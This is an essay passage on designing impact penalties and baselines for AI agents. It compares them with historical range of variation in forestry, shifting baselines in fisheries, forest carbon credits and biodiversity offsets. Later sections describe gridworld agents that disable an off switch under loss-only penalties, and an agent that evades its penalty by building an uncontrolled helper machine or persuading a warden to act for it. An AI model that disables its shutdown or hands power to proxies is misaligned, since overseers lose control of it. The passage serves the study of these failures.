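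Current policy doesn't name a date. The National Park Service's *Natural Resource Management* defines a "natural condition" as the one that would occur "in the absence of human dominance over the landscape". This is close to an inaction baseline with humanity in place of the agent. The word "dominance" allows for people who hunted or burned without controlling everything, but somebody still has to decide when burning a meadow becomes dominance. That decision affects what managers may do, because the Park Service generally won't intervene in natural processes except to restore what human activity has disrupted. If the old burning was part of the natural condition, stopping it was the disruption, and managers may light fires to repair it.

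### From a date to a range

A single date would also be a flawed baseline even if nobody had ever lived in the parks, because fires, floods and insect outbreaks keep changing a forest, and its condition on any one date is partly due to chance. From the 1980s, American land managers increasingly used a *historical range of variation* instead, which is the span of conditions a place went through over some past period.

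*Historic Variability* (Millar 2014) describes how the US Forest Service used the idea in California. Planners first reconstructed the historic range from evidence of the past. They chose desired conditions within that range, described the present forest, and worked out how to move it toward those conditions. A penalty based on this range would be zero inside it and grow only outside it, so an agent would have no reason to counteract an ordinary bad year.

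An agent penalized only for leaving the historical range could also do a lot of harm. Suppose that over the past century the marsh had between 60 and 140 nesting pairs, with the low of 60 set in one terrible year. An agent that finds 100 pairs could destroy 40 without penalty. Landres, Morgan and Swanson (1999), in *Overview of the Use of Natural Variability Concepts in Managing Ecological Systems*, warn against using the range alone because rare extremes define its ends. Managers could instead use the middle 80% of years, say 85 to 115 pairs, but an agent could then hold the marsh at 85 every year, which might never have happened before. To prevent that, the penalty would also have to cover how often low years come and how quickly the birds recover. Landres and colleagues recommend describing the frequency and rate of change too.

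Some foresters have used past fires and windstorms to justify targets for cutting timber, as Landres and colleagues report, although logging may have very different long-term effects from a fire. The area cleared might be within the historical range even though the cause was new. An AI agent whose penalty tracked only tree cover could likewise log within that range without being penalized.

Planners also have to choose the period. One large project in the interior Columbia Basin used the last 2,000 years. Landres and colleagues hold that no period is correct in advance, and that people must choose one by stating their goals and values openly. Ten years later, *The use of historical range and variability (HRV) in landscape management* (Keane, Hessburg and colleagues, 2009) called the range "an objective reference for many applications". Landres and Swanson worked on both papers. The two statements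 are compatible only if "objective" describes what is measured after people have chosen the period. For example, tree rings can show how often a forest burned between 1600 and 1850, but not whether that is the period to copy.

In practice most planners used the centuries just before European settlement. Millar shows that this was a poor choice because those centuries fell in the Little Ice Age, a cold period from about 1400 to 1920 when many of today's forests took root. A manager who restores the forest of 1800 gets one suited to a colder climate than its seedlings will grow up in. The climate wasn't consistent over the whole 2,000-year period, which also includes several centuries of warmth and severe drought that ended around 1300. Millar would allow warmer periods as rough guides for badly degraded land, but otherwise recommends studying history to learn how forests respond to change,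 not to set targets.

The National Park System Advisory Board reached a similar view in *Revisiting Leopold* (2012), which replaced the vignette with the goal of managing parks for "continuous change that is not yet fully understood". This goal accounts better for a changing climate, but nobody could calculate a deviation from it. The report also says managers should preserve ecological integrity, which may include "a full complement of native animal and plant species". Deciding which species are native requires a reference date, so some of the old baseline remains.

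### Losses that nobody remembers

A baseline can also move without anyone deciding to move it. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how fisheries scientists tend to treat the stocks they knew at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. By the time the next generation begins, the stocks have shrunk, and the new scientists treat the smaller stocks as normal. Everyone may correctly measure the decline during their own career and still miss most of the total. Pauly tells of a colleague's grandfather who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his nets. A scientist who had never heard of tuna in those waters would not think to list them as missing.

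Shifting baseline syndrome is so plausible that people often repeat the idea without evidence. *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) argues that a proper test must show that the environment really changed and that people's reports fit the independent record of that change. Otherwise, an old fisher who remembers bigger catches may only be nostalgic. The paper also distinguishes generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what the past was like, from personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now.

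Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues published the best-known survey in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). They interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young ones had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had once been common near the shore. Longer careers explain some of the difference, since they give fishers more time to see sites depleted and more chances of an exceptional day, but they don't explain why the young hadn't heard about the earlier abundance from the old.

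People can forget a whole species in the same way. *Rapidly shifting baselines in Yangtze fishing communities and local memory of extinct species* (Turvey, Barrett and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews in these communities about the baiji, a river dolphin, and the Yangtze paddlefish, which could grow several metres long. Younger people were much less likely to recognise or name either animal, although both had been in the river within their parents' lifetimes.

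A British study comes closer to a proper test, because volunteers have counted the country's birds systematically since the 1960s. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues compared those counts with what more than 300 people said about ten familiar species. Younger and less experienced people knew less about how common the birds used to be, and were less likely to think that some of the declining species needed help. A single survey can't fully separate the effect of being born later from the effect of being young. That would require questioning the same people again decades later. The result still supports Pauly's practical worry that people who don't know about a loss will ask for less to be restored.

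### Credits for trees that were never in danger

The baselines so far look backwards. Markets for carbon credits use a forecast. A company that wants to compensate for its emissions can pay a project to protect a forest, and receives one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that the protection keeps out of the air. The number of credits depends on a subtraction:

credits = emissions forecast without the project − emissions with the project

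Once a forest project exists, nobody can observe how much of its forest would have been cleared without it. Verra, the largest registry of credits for avoided deforestation, had developers estimate this. Under its older rules, a developer usually chose a nearby reference region, measured how fast people had been clearing it, and projected a similar rate onto the project's forest for the next ten years.

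A developer can earn more credits by forecasting more deforestation. In a hypothetical project, the developer forecasts that people would clear 2,000 hectares without the project, and they clear 300 with it. The project receives credits for 1,700 hectares. If people would have cleared only 600 without it, the project saved 300 hectares, and about 18% of the credits are genuine. Had the developer chosen a reference region that implied 3,000 hectares, the project would have earned credits for another 1,000 without saving any more forest. Nobody in the transaction has a strong reason to object, because the developer hires the auditor, the registry earns a fee on each credit, and the buyer wants credits to be plentiful and cheap.

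A forecast can also be too pessimistic even when the forecaster is honest. *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) examined 12 projects whose developers assumed in their baselines that the high deforestation of earlier years would continue. But Brazil's government had reduced clearing across the whole region after 2004, so the projects received credit for a decline that also happened outside them.

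In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), the same group, West, Wunder and colleagues, studied 26 projects in six countries across South America, Africa and Asia. They used a method called *synthetic control*. For each project, they weighted and combined areas without projects so that the combination roughly matched the site's rate of forest loss before the project began. They used later forest loss in the combined areas to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 with enough public information, developers expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparison supported only 5.4 million, or about 6%. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits to compensate for emissions.

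Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) replied in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that unsuitable data had produced poorly matched and unstable comparison areas, and that calculation errors had made the projects look worse. The criticism has some force and makes the 6% figure uncertain, because a synthetic control is only as good as the areas available to build it from.

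Other methods rate the projects more favorably, but not the credits. In *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects at reducing deforestation and degradation in the moist tropics*, Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022) matched small plots inside 40 projects in nine countries with similar plots outside. Deforestation was 47% lower inside during the first five years. A project can halve deforestation and still sell credits that mostly represent no real reduction, as the invented forest does, because halving a low rate of clearing saves little compared with a forecast that assumed a high one. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects of several kinds. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions, and about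 25% for projects against deforestation. The true share for forests is uncertain, but all of these estimates are far below what buyers paid for.

Under rules Verra introduced in November 2023, developers no longer make the forecast. Verra instead obtains deforestation data for a whole country or province and uses a map of clearing risk to divide the expected loss among projects. It also updates the baseline every six years instead of every ten. Developers no longer choose the reference region, which was the easiest part of the old method to abuse, but they still choose where to start a project, so they may prefer places where the map overstates the risk. A forecast based on past clearing will also still be wrong when a government changes its policy.

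Since 2022, Verra has also had a method for some managed forests that drops most of the forecasting. It matches the project with similar plots from a national forest inventory and follows both over time. If storms or timber prices affect both, the baseline changes too.

### Offsets that plan for decline

Biodiversity offsets use similar forecasts to permit damage. A developer who clears habitat must produce an equal gain somewhere else, so that the total shows "no net loss". (This differs from an agent's offsetting, which undoes the change itself.) The gain can be new habitat, but many governments also accept *averted loss*, which means protecting existing habitat that would otherwise have declined.

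*Locking in loss* (Maron, Bull and colleagues, 2015) examined Australian governments' biodiversity offset rules. All of them accepted averted loss as an offset, but few stated the rate of decline they assumed. Working backwards from the formulas, Maron and colleagues found assumed losses of up to 4.2% a year. On average, the assumed decline was more than five times the recent rate of vegetation loss.

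At an assumed loss rate of 4.2% a year, 100 hectares of woodland would shrink to about 42 in twenty years. A developer who protects those 100 hectares can therefore claim to have saved 58, and may clear 58 elsewhere. If the true rate is a fifth of that, about 84 hectares would have remained without protection, so protecting the woodland saves only about 16 hectares and leaves about 42 of the 58 cleared hectares uncompensated.

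Even if the forecast and every other number in the calculation were right, the trade would still leave 100 hectares where there had been 158. "No net loss" here means no loss beyond the expected decline, so the more decline a government expects, the more clearing it can approve. Building on the other 58 hectares also removes any chance that people would have stopped the decline there by other means.

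In *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting*, Gibbons, Macintosh and colleagues (2018) examined one such policy in New South Wales. Over ten years, the state approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation and set aside nearly four times as much, 83,459 hectares, as offsets. But 82% of the offset area was vegetation that already existed, and the policy overestimated how quickly it would have disappeared without protection. The researchers calculated that the offsets would take 146 years to make up for the area of vegetation lost.

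One proposed remedy is to replace the expected decline with a target (Simmonds, Sonter and colleagues, 2020, *Moving from biodiversity offsets to a target-based approach for ecological compensation*). If a government wants twice as much of some habitat as it has now, a developer who destroys one hectare has to create two. This requires no forecast, but the government has to commit to a numerical target.

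England chose a simpler rule. Since February 2024, most large developments have had to leave habitat worth 10% more than what was there before building, and to maintain the gain for 30 years. The baseline is the site's present state, which is easy to inspect, but a landowner could lower it by bulldozing a meadow before the assessment. Assessors must therefore use a site's earlier condition if someone has degraded it without permission since 30 January 2020. Damage before that date doesn't count, so if a field lost its hedges in the 1970s, the 10% gain is measured against the field without them.

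### Who forecasts the marsh

An inaction baseline for an agent is also a forecast, and the company operating the agent may benefit from a pessimistic one. An operator who supplied a forecast of 80 pairs for the marsh would remove the penalty on the short route, just as the agent's own mistaken belief did. With λ at 1, the long route would then score 35, against 50 for the short one, because it would be penalized for leaving ten more pairs than the baseline. The agent would follow its objective correctly and destroy ten pairs because of the operator's forecast.

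The agency could have someone other than the operator make the forecast, as Verra did with developers. Better still, it could monitor several similar marshes that no agent enters. If they lose an average of 12% of their pairs over the season, the baseline for this marsh is 88 pairs. A storm that hits the whole coast would then lower the baseline automatically, which can't happen with a forecast made in advance.

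The comparison marshes have two drawbacks. The results of the comparison arrive at the end of the season, so the agent still has to predict them when choosing a route, though it gains nothing by predicting wrongly. Somebody also has to keep agents out of enough marshes. As agents spread, the untouched marshes will be fewer and less typical, perhaps because nobody found them worth measuring.

### Fifty tasks at 1% each

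An agent can lose track of past changes more easily than a generation of scientists can. A designer who uses the starting-state baseline has to decide when the agent starts. If it starts anew with each deployment, the changes it made in earlier deployments become part of the baseline. The stepwise baseline resets in this way at every step.

Suppose an agency sends an agent into the marsh fifty times, and each task destroys 1% of the pairs then present. If nothing else changes, the first task destroys one of the 100 pairs, the fiftieth destroys about 0.6, and about 60.5 pairs (100 × 0.99⁵⁰) remain. The following table gives the penalty at the fiftieth task, which starts with 61.1 pairs, when λ is 1.

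| What the agent does at the fiftieth task | Penalty against the original 100 pairs | Penalty against the 61.1 pairs it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys another 1% | 39.5 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 38.9 | 0 |
| Restores one pair | 37.9 | 1 |

The penalties in the right-hand column add up to 39.5 points over the fifty tasks, the same as for destroying all those pairs at once. But each task needs to be worth only about a point more than a harmless alternative for the damage to go ahead, and the penalty is, if anything, lower at 61 pairs than at 100. An agent that repaired some of the damage would also lose a point for each pair it restored, because the penalty treats any departure from 61.1 as a change. Penalizing only losses would remove that deduction, but it still wouldn't reward the repair.

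Keeping the baseline at 100 forever has the opposite fault. It creates a strong interference incentive, because an idle agent would lose 38.9 points for damage that earlier deployments did. The Leopold board's baseline has the same fault.

The agency could keep the original count as a record without using it as a baseline. It might cap the total loss from all deployments at five pairs. Five tasks would nearly reach that cap, and the sixth would have to find a gentler method or wait for a person to approve more losses. If the agency wanted to restore the lost birds or deter poachers, it could make each a separate task.

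Such a limit works only if someone attributes each loss correctly. An operator that predicted the pairs would disappear anyway would report that its task had used up none of the five.

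## Measuring how much has been changed

The marsh calculations so far measure change by counting nesting pairs. An agent whose penalty depended only on that count could drain half the marsh without penalty, provided the birds moved to the other half. A designer who wants to protect more than the birds needs a broader deviation measure, but it can't cover everything, because every action changes almost everything slightly.

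Armstrong and Levinstein treat specifying which changes count as the basic difficulty with low impact. Switching on a machine moves some particles, which move others, and the differences grow over time. People wouldn't mind if the US president's atoms ended up slightly to the left of where they would have been, but they would mind if the machine escaped and killed everyone. Both outcomes are rearrangements of particles, so a measure of impact has to distinguish between them.

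### Billions of coarse measurements

One approach is to ignore the particles and compare larger features of the world. In its simplest form:

deviation = Σ wᵢ × |fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s′)|

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, fᵢ is a feature such as the water level, and wᵢ is the weight the designer gives it. Counting nesting pairs is the case with one feature and a weight of 1.

Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of such features. They treat two worlds as the same if every feature has the same value in both. Then they compare how likely each combination of values, V, is with and without the AI:

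R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V with the AI on) − P(V with the AI off)|

The AI only has to estimate these probabilities, and the features can be defined roughly. For example, the closing numbers of a stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. If the exchange disappeared, the wire might carry noise, but the AI could still compare the noise in one future with the noise in another. However, the designer has to leave out features that the AI changes just by running, such as its own electricity use.

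Using so many features is meant to stop the AI from doing anything large without disturbing some of them, but it also means this formula can give a large change a low score. Suppose that with the AI off, the world is equally likely to end up in any of 1,000 combinations, and with the AI on, in any of 1,000 different ones. The two futures share no combinations, yet R is only 0.001, because that is the largest gap in probability for any one combination. Adding up all the gaps would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein say softer versions of the maximum could also work. With billions of features, something like a sum seems necessary.

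A better formula doesn't make up for badly chosen features. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses points for the mass of waste it releases. It can use a reaction that produces a little toxic waste or one that produces more waste, all of it harmless oxygen. The agent picks the toxic reaction because its waste has less mass. Changing λ doesn't help, since the agent shuts the plant down if λ is high and still picks the toxic reaction if λ is lower.

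Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a measure that needs no list of features. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace that anyone could find today probably had little impact. In the same way, one could ask how much data an ideal observer would need, fifty years from now, to become fairly confident that the AI had been running. The less data needed, the greater the impact. This measure might catch an AI that remade the world, but it works badly for a marsh, because a harmless signpost is easy to detect, while normal variation in bird numbers could hide the loss of ten nesting pairs.

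### One vase or a hundred

Other measures are based on what the agent could still do. Let reach(x, y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the quickest route, and γ is at most 1. (If chance affects the route, reach is the average of γᴺ.) The simplest such measure is *unreachability*:

unreachability = 1 − reach(s, s′)

With γ at 1, the number of steps doesn't matter. The deviation is 0 if the agent can certainly get back to the baseline and 1 if it can't get back at all. An agent therefore gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would count the same. Once an agent making an omelette has broken an egg, it has incurred the maximum penalty and has no reason to be careful with anything else.

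To correct this, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It compares the agent's access to every state, x, and not only to the baseline:

relative reachability = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0), summed over all n states

Suppose a toy marsh has four states. The agent could reach all four from the baseline but can reach only two now. With γ at 1, the differences in reachability are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent loses access to a third state, the deviation rises to 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases if the baseline were among the lost states.

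Krakovna and colleagues tested the two measures in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per move. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right. The agent can push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither path allows a return to the exact starting state.

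On the hidden scale from 0 to 1, agents with no penalty scored 0 because they pushed the box into the corner. With every baseline, agents penalised for unreachability also scored 0, while agents penalised for relative reachability scored close to 1. This is good evidence that the deviation measure caused the difference in scores, since the researchers tuned λ separately for each combination of baseline and deviation measure and nothing else about the task changed.

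Relative reachability increases with the amount of damage, but not always in a sensible way. Suppose a room has 100 vases, and only the vases and the agent's position can change. While every vase is intact, the agent can reach all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase puts half of these combinations out of reach, which is a deviation of 0.5. Breaking two raises the deviation to 0.75, and breaking ten raises it to 0.999. Breaking the other 90 would add less than 0.001 in total, so an agent that has already broken ten has almost no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which could correct this, though someone would have to choose the weights.

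### Goals the agent will never pursue

*Attainable utility preservation*, the measure that Turner and colleagues introduced, uses goals in place of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent won't actually pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could get from function i if it took action a in state s and pursued only that goal afterwards. Then:

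penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

In the marsh, the auxiliary goals might be keeping nests dry, moving a boat and photographing reeds. Suppose the agent could score 10, 10 and 5 on them after doing nothing, and 6, 12 and 5 after cutting a channel. The absolute changes are 4, 2 and 0, for a total of 6. Dividing by 25, the total score after doing nothing, gives 0.24, so the agent loses 0.24λ for cutting the channel.

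Turner and colleagues designed this method for cases where the task reward is wrong and people will want to correct it later. Spilled paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, which may include the goal the designers intended. An agent that keeps many goals achievable will probably keep the intended one achievable too, even if nobody specified it. In their gridworlds, as few as five randomly chosen auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent careful.

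Random goals work in a gridworld because it contains little besides the agent, the walls and the crate the agent shouldn't push, so nearly any goal depends on the crate. In a marsh described down to its molecules, nearly any random goal would be about molecules, so somebody would have to choose goals that involve the nests.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Each possible future task, i, is to reach a particular state. The agent receives an extra reward for keeping these tasks achievable:

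extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

F(i) is the probability of task i, and β sets how much future tasks count. D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps to the goal from the actual state, and Nᵢ(s′) is the number from the baseline. Because the reward uses the larger of these two numbers, the agent gains nothing by doing better than the baseline. If a task would take five steps from the baseline and takes eight now, the agent gets γ⁸ for it. If the task takes three steps now, the agent gets γ⁵, the same as if it had changed nothing. In a deterministic environment, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

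They repeated the box test with this reward. Agents rewarded only for being able to return to the start pushed the box into the corner in every episode, and agents with the exact future-task reward never did. When a small neural network estimated the reward, agents pushed the box into the corner 0.22 times per episode. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, the exact version avoided both possible side effects, while the estimated version caused 0.53 per episode. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory.

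This justification is easier to defend than a general dislike of change, but it makes the marsh valuable only as a place for future tasks. If the designer is sure that nobody will ever want anything done there, F(i) is zero for every task that involves the marsh, and the agent has no reason to protect it.

### Whether gains should count

Relative reachability and the future-task reward give the agent a reason to avoid losses, but not gains. Attainable utility preservation penalises both. In the channel example, a losses-only version would ignore the easier boat trip, reducing the penalty from 0.24λ to 0.16λ. Turner and colleagues had a reason for penalising gains too.

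Suppose an agent expects people to switch it off if it does nothing. In that baseline, it can achieve none of the auxiliary goals. Disabling the off switch can only increase what it can achieve, so a penalty that counts only losses is zero. A penalty that also counts gains is large, because disabling the switch improves the agent's prospects on nearly every goal.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses in relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch. Agents penalised for gains as well left it alone. With the starting-state baseline, no penalised agent disabled the switch, probably because disabling it can't be undone. Turner and colleagues also found that their agent failed the off-switch test when the only change to its penalty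 was to ignore gains. The result depends on how the simulation represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that it doesn't hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

Penalizing gains as well as losses makes the agent less useful. An agent that clears a fallen tree from the warden's path makes many goals easier to reach and loses points for it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while doing its job, discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. A penalty on all changes would discourage it from removing the gas.

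This drawback could be an advantage for a designer who wants the agent to leave a marsh alone. Paul Taylor's rule of non-interference also forbids help, and an agent that loses points for changes has less reason to improve the marsh. But the penalty only partly matches Taylor's rule, because it measures changes in what the agent can do. Lifting a drowning chick out of the water hardly changes the agent's abilities, so the penalty is close to zero, even though Taylor would object to the rescue.

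### Venus, the planets and the weather

Impact measures that ignore what people value do badly on very large and very distant effects. Suppose an AI finds a cure for cancer and warms Venus by one degree along the way. The warming, like a change in the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io, would be an acceptable side effect but an alarming failure to keep impact low. With a feature-based measure, the designer has to choose a weight for the temperature of Venus, and no single weight can both allow acceptable side effects and keep impact low.

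Relative reachability may not detect the problem at all. If the AI can cool Venus again, it can still reach every state it could reach before, so with γ at 1 the deviation is zero. The more control the AI had over the planet, the less its effect on the planet would count. Attainable utility does better here if it includes gains, because acquiring the power to heat and cool Venus would make many goals easier to achieve.

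Naiff and Goel recount a case that shows the danger of measuring impact by physical size. An AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, and that within a billion years this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets. If the deviation measure is the amount of mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison, so an agent that had to choose between preventing the two would protect the orbits. The designer could ignore effects more than a century away, but this would remove from the calculation not only the orbits but also any slow damage to the marsh after that point.

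The weather is harder to exclude because it affects things people care about. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger now could alter later weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. As with the voter's breakfast, comparing single histories would make almost any action seem to have an enormous effect. Using coarser features helps a little, because the marsh's average rainfall over ten years is less sensitive to a lifted finger than the date of its next storm.

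Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some of the differences will show up in coarse features too. A more advanced system might also replace its features with finer ones to predict better. They add that the penalty's effect depends on which actions the weather is sensitive to. The penalty does little harm if the weather reacts strongly to the agent firing a weapon and so the agent doesn't fire, but it stops all work if the weather reacts to the agent walking. They want the deviation measure to distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. But a hurricane over empty ocean may do less harm than a shower that floods the nests, so someone has to specify which changes matter.

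Another answer is to count only effects the agent can predict. Donald Hobson defends a version of this in a comment on a 2019 post by Stuart Armstrong. The agent could shuffle an already well-shuffled pack of cards, even if the order later turned out to matter. It could also walk about without worrying about storms, since it is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. But it could not twitch its elbow in a way it knew would cause a hurricane. This matches how people assign responsibility. However, an agent that forecasts very well can foresee a storm from every route it might take across a marsh, which leaves it no acceptable route.

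### Whether a measure can do without human values

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), the post Hobson was answering, returns to the bucket of water that an agent knocks into a pool and asks whether the agent can undo the spill. The answer depends on why the water matters to people, even though the physical event is the same. If they want only a bucketful of water, the agent can refill the bucket from the pool. If a factory needs the exact balance of salts, undoing the spill takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, nothing can undo it. Armstrong argues that the agent can't solve this by avoiding all buckets, because nearly every action causes some permanent loss by some possible standard, and an agent that avoided all such losses would do nothing.

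The argument generalizes to the claim that no measure can be safe, useful and independent of human values at once. Without information about values, a safe measure has to treat any permanent change as a possible disaster. Walking across the marsh permanently rearranges the mud, so the agent stays on the bank. If the designer lowers λ until the agent crosses, the penalty will also permit a disaster that involves no more physical change than the walk.

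In another comment on the post, Michael Cohen thinks attainable utility might capture part of what people value without anyone specifying it. For most goals, the loss from spilling the bucket is roughly the price of replacing its contents, so spilling an expensive mixture of salts would incur a larger penalty than spilling tap water. This could work for the factory, but it fails for the bath water. Replacement water is cheap, but the widow doesn't want it, for the same reason that a perfect copy didn't satisfy Elliot.

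Turner objects that the bucket is the wrong test. He thinks the measure is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want. He sees no harm in an agent being needlessly careful with buckets. Armstrong replies that sometimes the agent has to knock over the bucket, or its equivalent, to get anything done.

Krakovna, also replying to the post, accepts that a measure may depend partly on human values, as long as it needs less information than a complete account of them. The designer can lower λ if the agent is crossing the pool to put out a fire, or give more weight to the states or goals that involve the water if it is precious. Armstrong accepts this, because people who disagree about values can often agree about what counts as a large impact. Naiff and Goel make the same point with Gandhi and Hitler, who would have agreed that invading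 Poland had a high impact. They suggest rating an act by the highest impact that anyone assigns to it.

This seems the right reply to the general claim, since it allows a measure to be both safe and useful, though the measure then requires some information about people. It works less well for a marsh, because few people would notice if a rare moss disappeared, whereas everyone notices an invasion. Using the highest rating doesn't help if none of the people have heard of the moss, since they would all rate its loss at zero.

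### A marsh the agent could rebuild

Even with well-chosen weights, measures of reachability encourage an agent to keep its options open rather than to leave things alone. With γ at 1, the agent gets no penalty for draining the marsh if it can later restore it to the same state. It doesn't have to restore it, so the marsh can stay dry for years without a penalty as long as the agent could still refill it and bring back the birds.

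Setting γ below 1 makes reversible changes count, but how much they count depends on the agent's speed. The table gives the unreachability of the original marsh after draining, with γ at 0.99.

| Steps the agent needs to rebuild the marsh | Unreachability | Penalty with λ at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.99 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.9 |

If draining the marsh earns an extra 5 points, the two slower agents leave it alone and the fastest one drains it. The birds lose their nests whenever the marsh is drained, even if the agent later changes its mind. Naiff and Goel describe the general problem. A powerful agent has so many actions available that it can change a great deal and still be able to reach its goals, so the penalty is weakest for the agents that could do the most damage.

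A measure based on features can have a similar gap. Naiff and Goel mention a penalty that penalizes the agent at each step for moving further from the baseline and reverses the penalty when it moves closer. Over a whole episode, these step-by-step amounts cancel, leaving only the final distance. The agent would receive no net penalty for a season in which no birds nested if the marsh was full again by the end.

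A designer could try to prevent this by penalising gains, so that the agent doesn't acquire the ability to rebuild marshes. That wouldn't restrain an agent that could already do so when it was switched on. The designer could also add a record of past disturbance to the state, as with provenance, so that the rebuilt marsh would no longer count as the same state. This works by making the disturbance irreversible by definition, so the measure then relies more on the record than on reachability.

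### What a second machine does

Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent itself can do, so Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical*. These measures can miss the actions of a second agent that the first one creates.

Suppose the marsh agent would lose points for gaining control of the main sluice. Instead, it builds a small machine that opens the sluice by itself and takes no orders. The agent's own abilities stay nearly the same, so its penalty is small, but the sluice opens. This works only if the agent doesn't control the machine when the machine starts to act, since otherwise the machine's abilities would count as the agent's. Building the machine must also not bring a large penalty. Naiff and Goel consider these conditions easy enough to meet that the measure would not really keep the agent from gaining power. The agent could get the same result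 by persuading a warden to open the sluice.

This affects penalties on gains more than penalties on losses. If the agent loses points because it can no longer reach some state, building a helper doesn't restore the lost options, so the trick doesn't help. But an agent penalized only for losses can gain power openly by taking control of the sluice, and it also has a reason to disable its off switch. The designer has to choose between a penalty that permits the agent to gain power and one that the agent can avoid by giving the power to something else.

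A measure based on nest counts or water levels doesn't have this weakness, provided the agent's forecast includes what the second machine will do. The loss of ten pairs then counts the same whichever machine causes the flooding.

### Measures ecologists use

Ecologists already measure change in a place without referring to anyone's abilities. In 2005 Robert Scholes and Reinette Biggs proposed the *biodiversity intactness index*, which compares the size of wild populations with their presumed size before modern land use. Leaving out the weights for land area and number of species:

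intactness = the average, over species, of population now ÷ population in the reference state

Because nobody had counted most of the species, Scholes and Biggs relied on specialists to judge how each kind of land use affects each group of plants and vertebrates.

A designer could turn this into a deviation measure by subtracting intactness from 1 and using the agent's baseline as the reference state. This use is our suggestion, not the ecologists'. It would avoid several of the problems above. An agent that drained the marsh would lose points while the populations were low, however quickly it could rebuild, and a second machine wouldn't help it.

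An average can hide losses, though. If herons fall by half, gulls rise by half and frogs stay the same, the ratios are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so the marsh counts as 100% intact. A related index, *mean species abundance*, caps each ratio at 1, which gives 83%. Capping the ratios amounts to counting only losses, which makes more sense here because an increase in gulls shouldn't make up for missing herons. Without the cap, one species that multiplied tenfold could hide the complete loss of nine others.

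Both indices treat a species that lives only in this marsh the same as one that lives everywhere. If the marsh has 100 equally weighted species and the agent wipes out one, intactness falls by one percentage point, even if that was the last population on Earth. A designer could give rare species more weight, as a feature-based measure allows. The indices usually leave out fungi, soil organisms and most insects because few people have counted them, so an agent penalised for a fall in the index would have no reason to spare them.

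These indices also don't capture why the populations are the size they are. If twenty pumps and a feeding station hold every species at its reference level, the marsh scores 100%, and an agent that switched the pumps off would lose points.

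## Places where doing nothing does not preserve

The US Wilderness Act describes wilderness as land that is "untrammeled by man" and managed "so as to preserve its natural conditions". Wilderness managers therefore have to care about both whether a place runs itself and what condition it is in. When nothing threatens a place, leaving it alone does both. But when a foreign weed is spreading or fires have stopped, a manager can either intervene and trammel the place, or hold back and let its natural conditions deteriorate.

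*Keeping It Wild 2* (Landres, Barns and colleagues, 2015) sets out a strategy for monitoring all 762 wildernesses that four federal agencies then managed. It divides the character of a wilderness into five qualities, two of which can conflict. Actions that intentionally manipulate the ecosystem lower the Untrammeled Quality, and the effects of modern civilization on the ecosystem lower the Natural Quality, whether or not anyone intended them. Spraying herbicide on a non-native weed therefore improves the Natural Quality and degrades the Untrammeled Quality.

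### Deciding whether an action tramples on wildness

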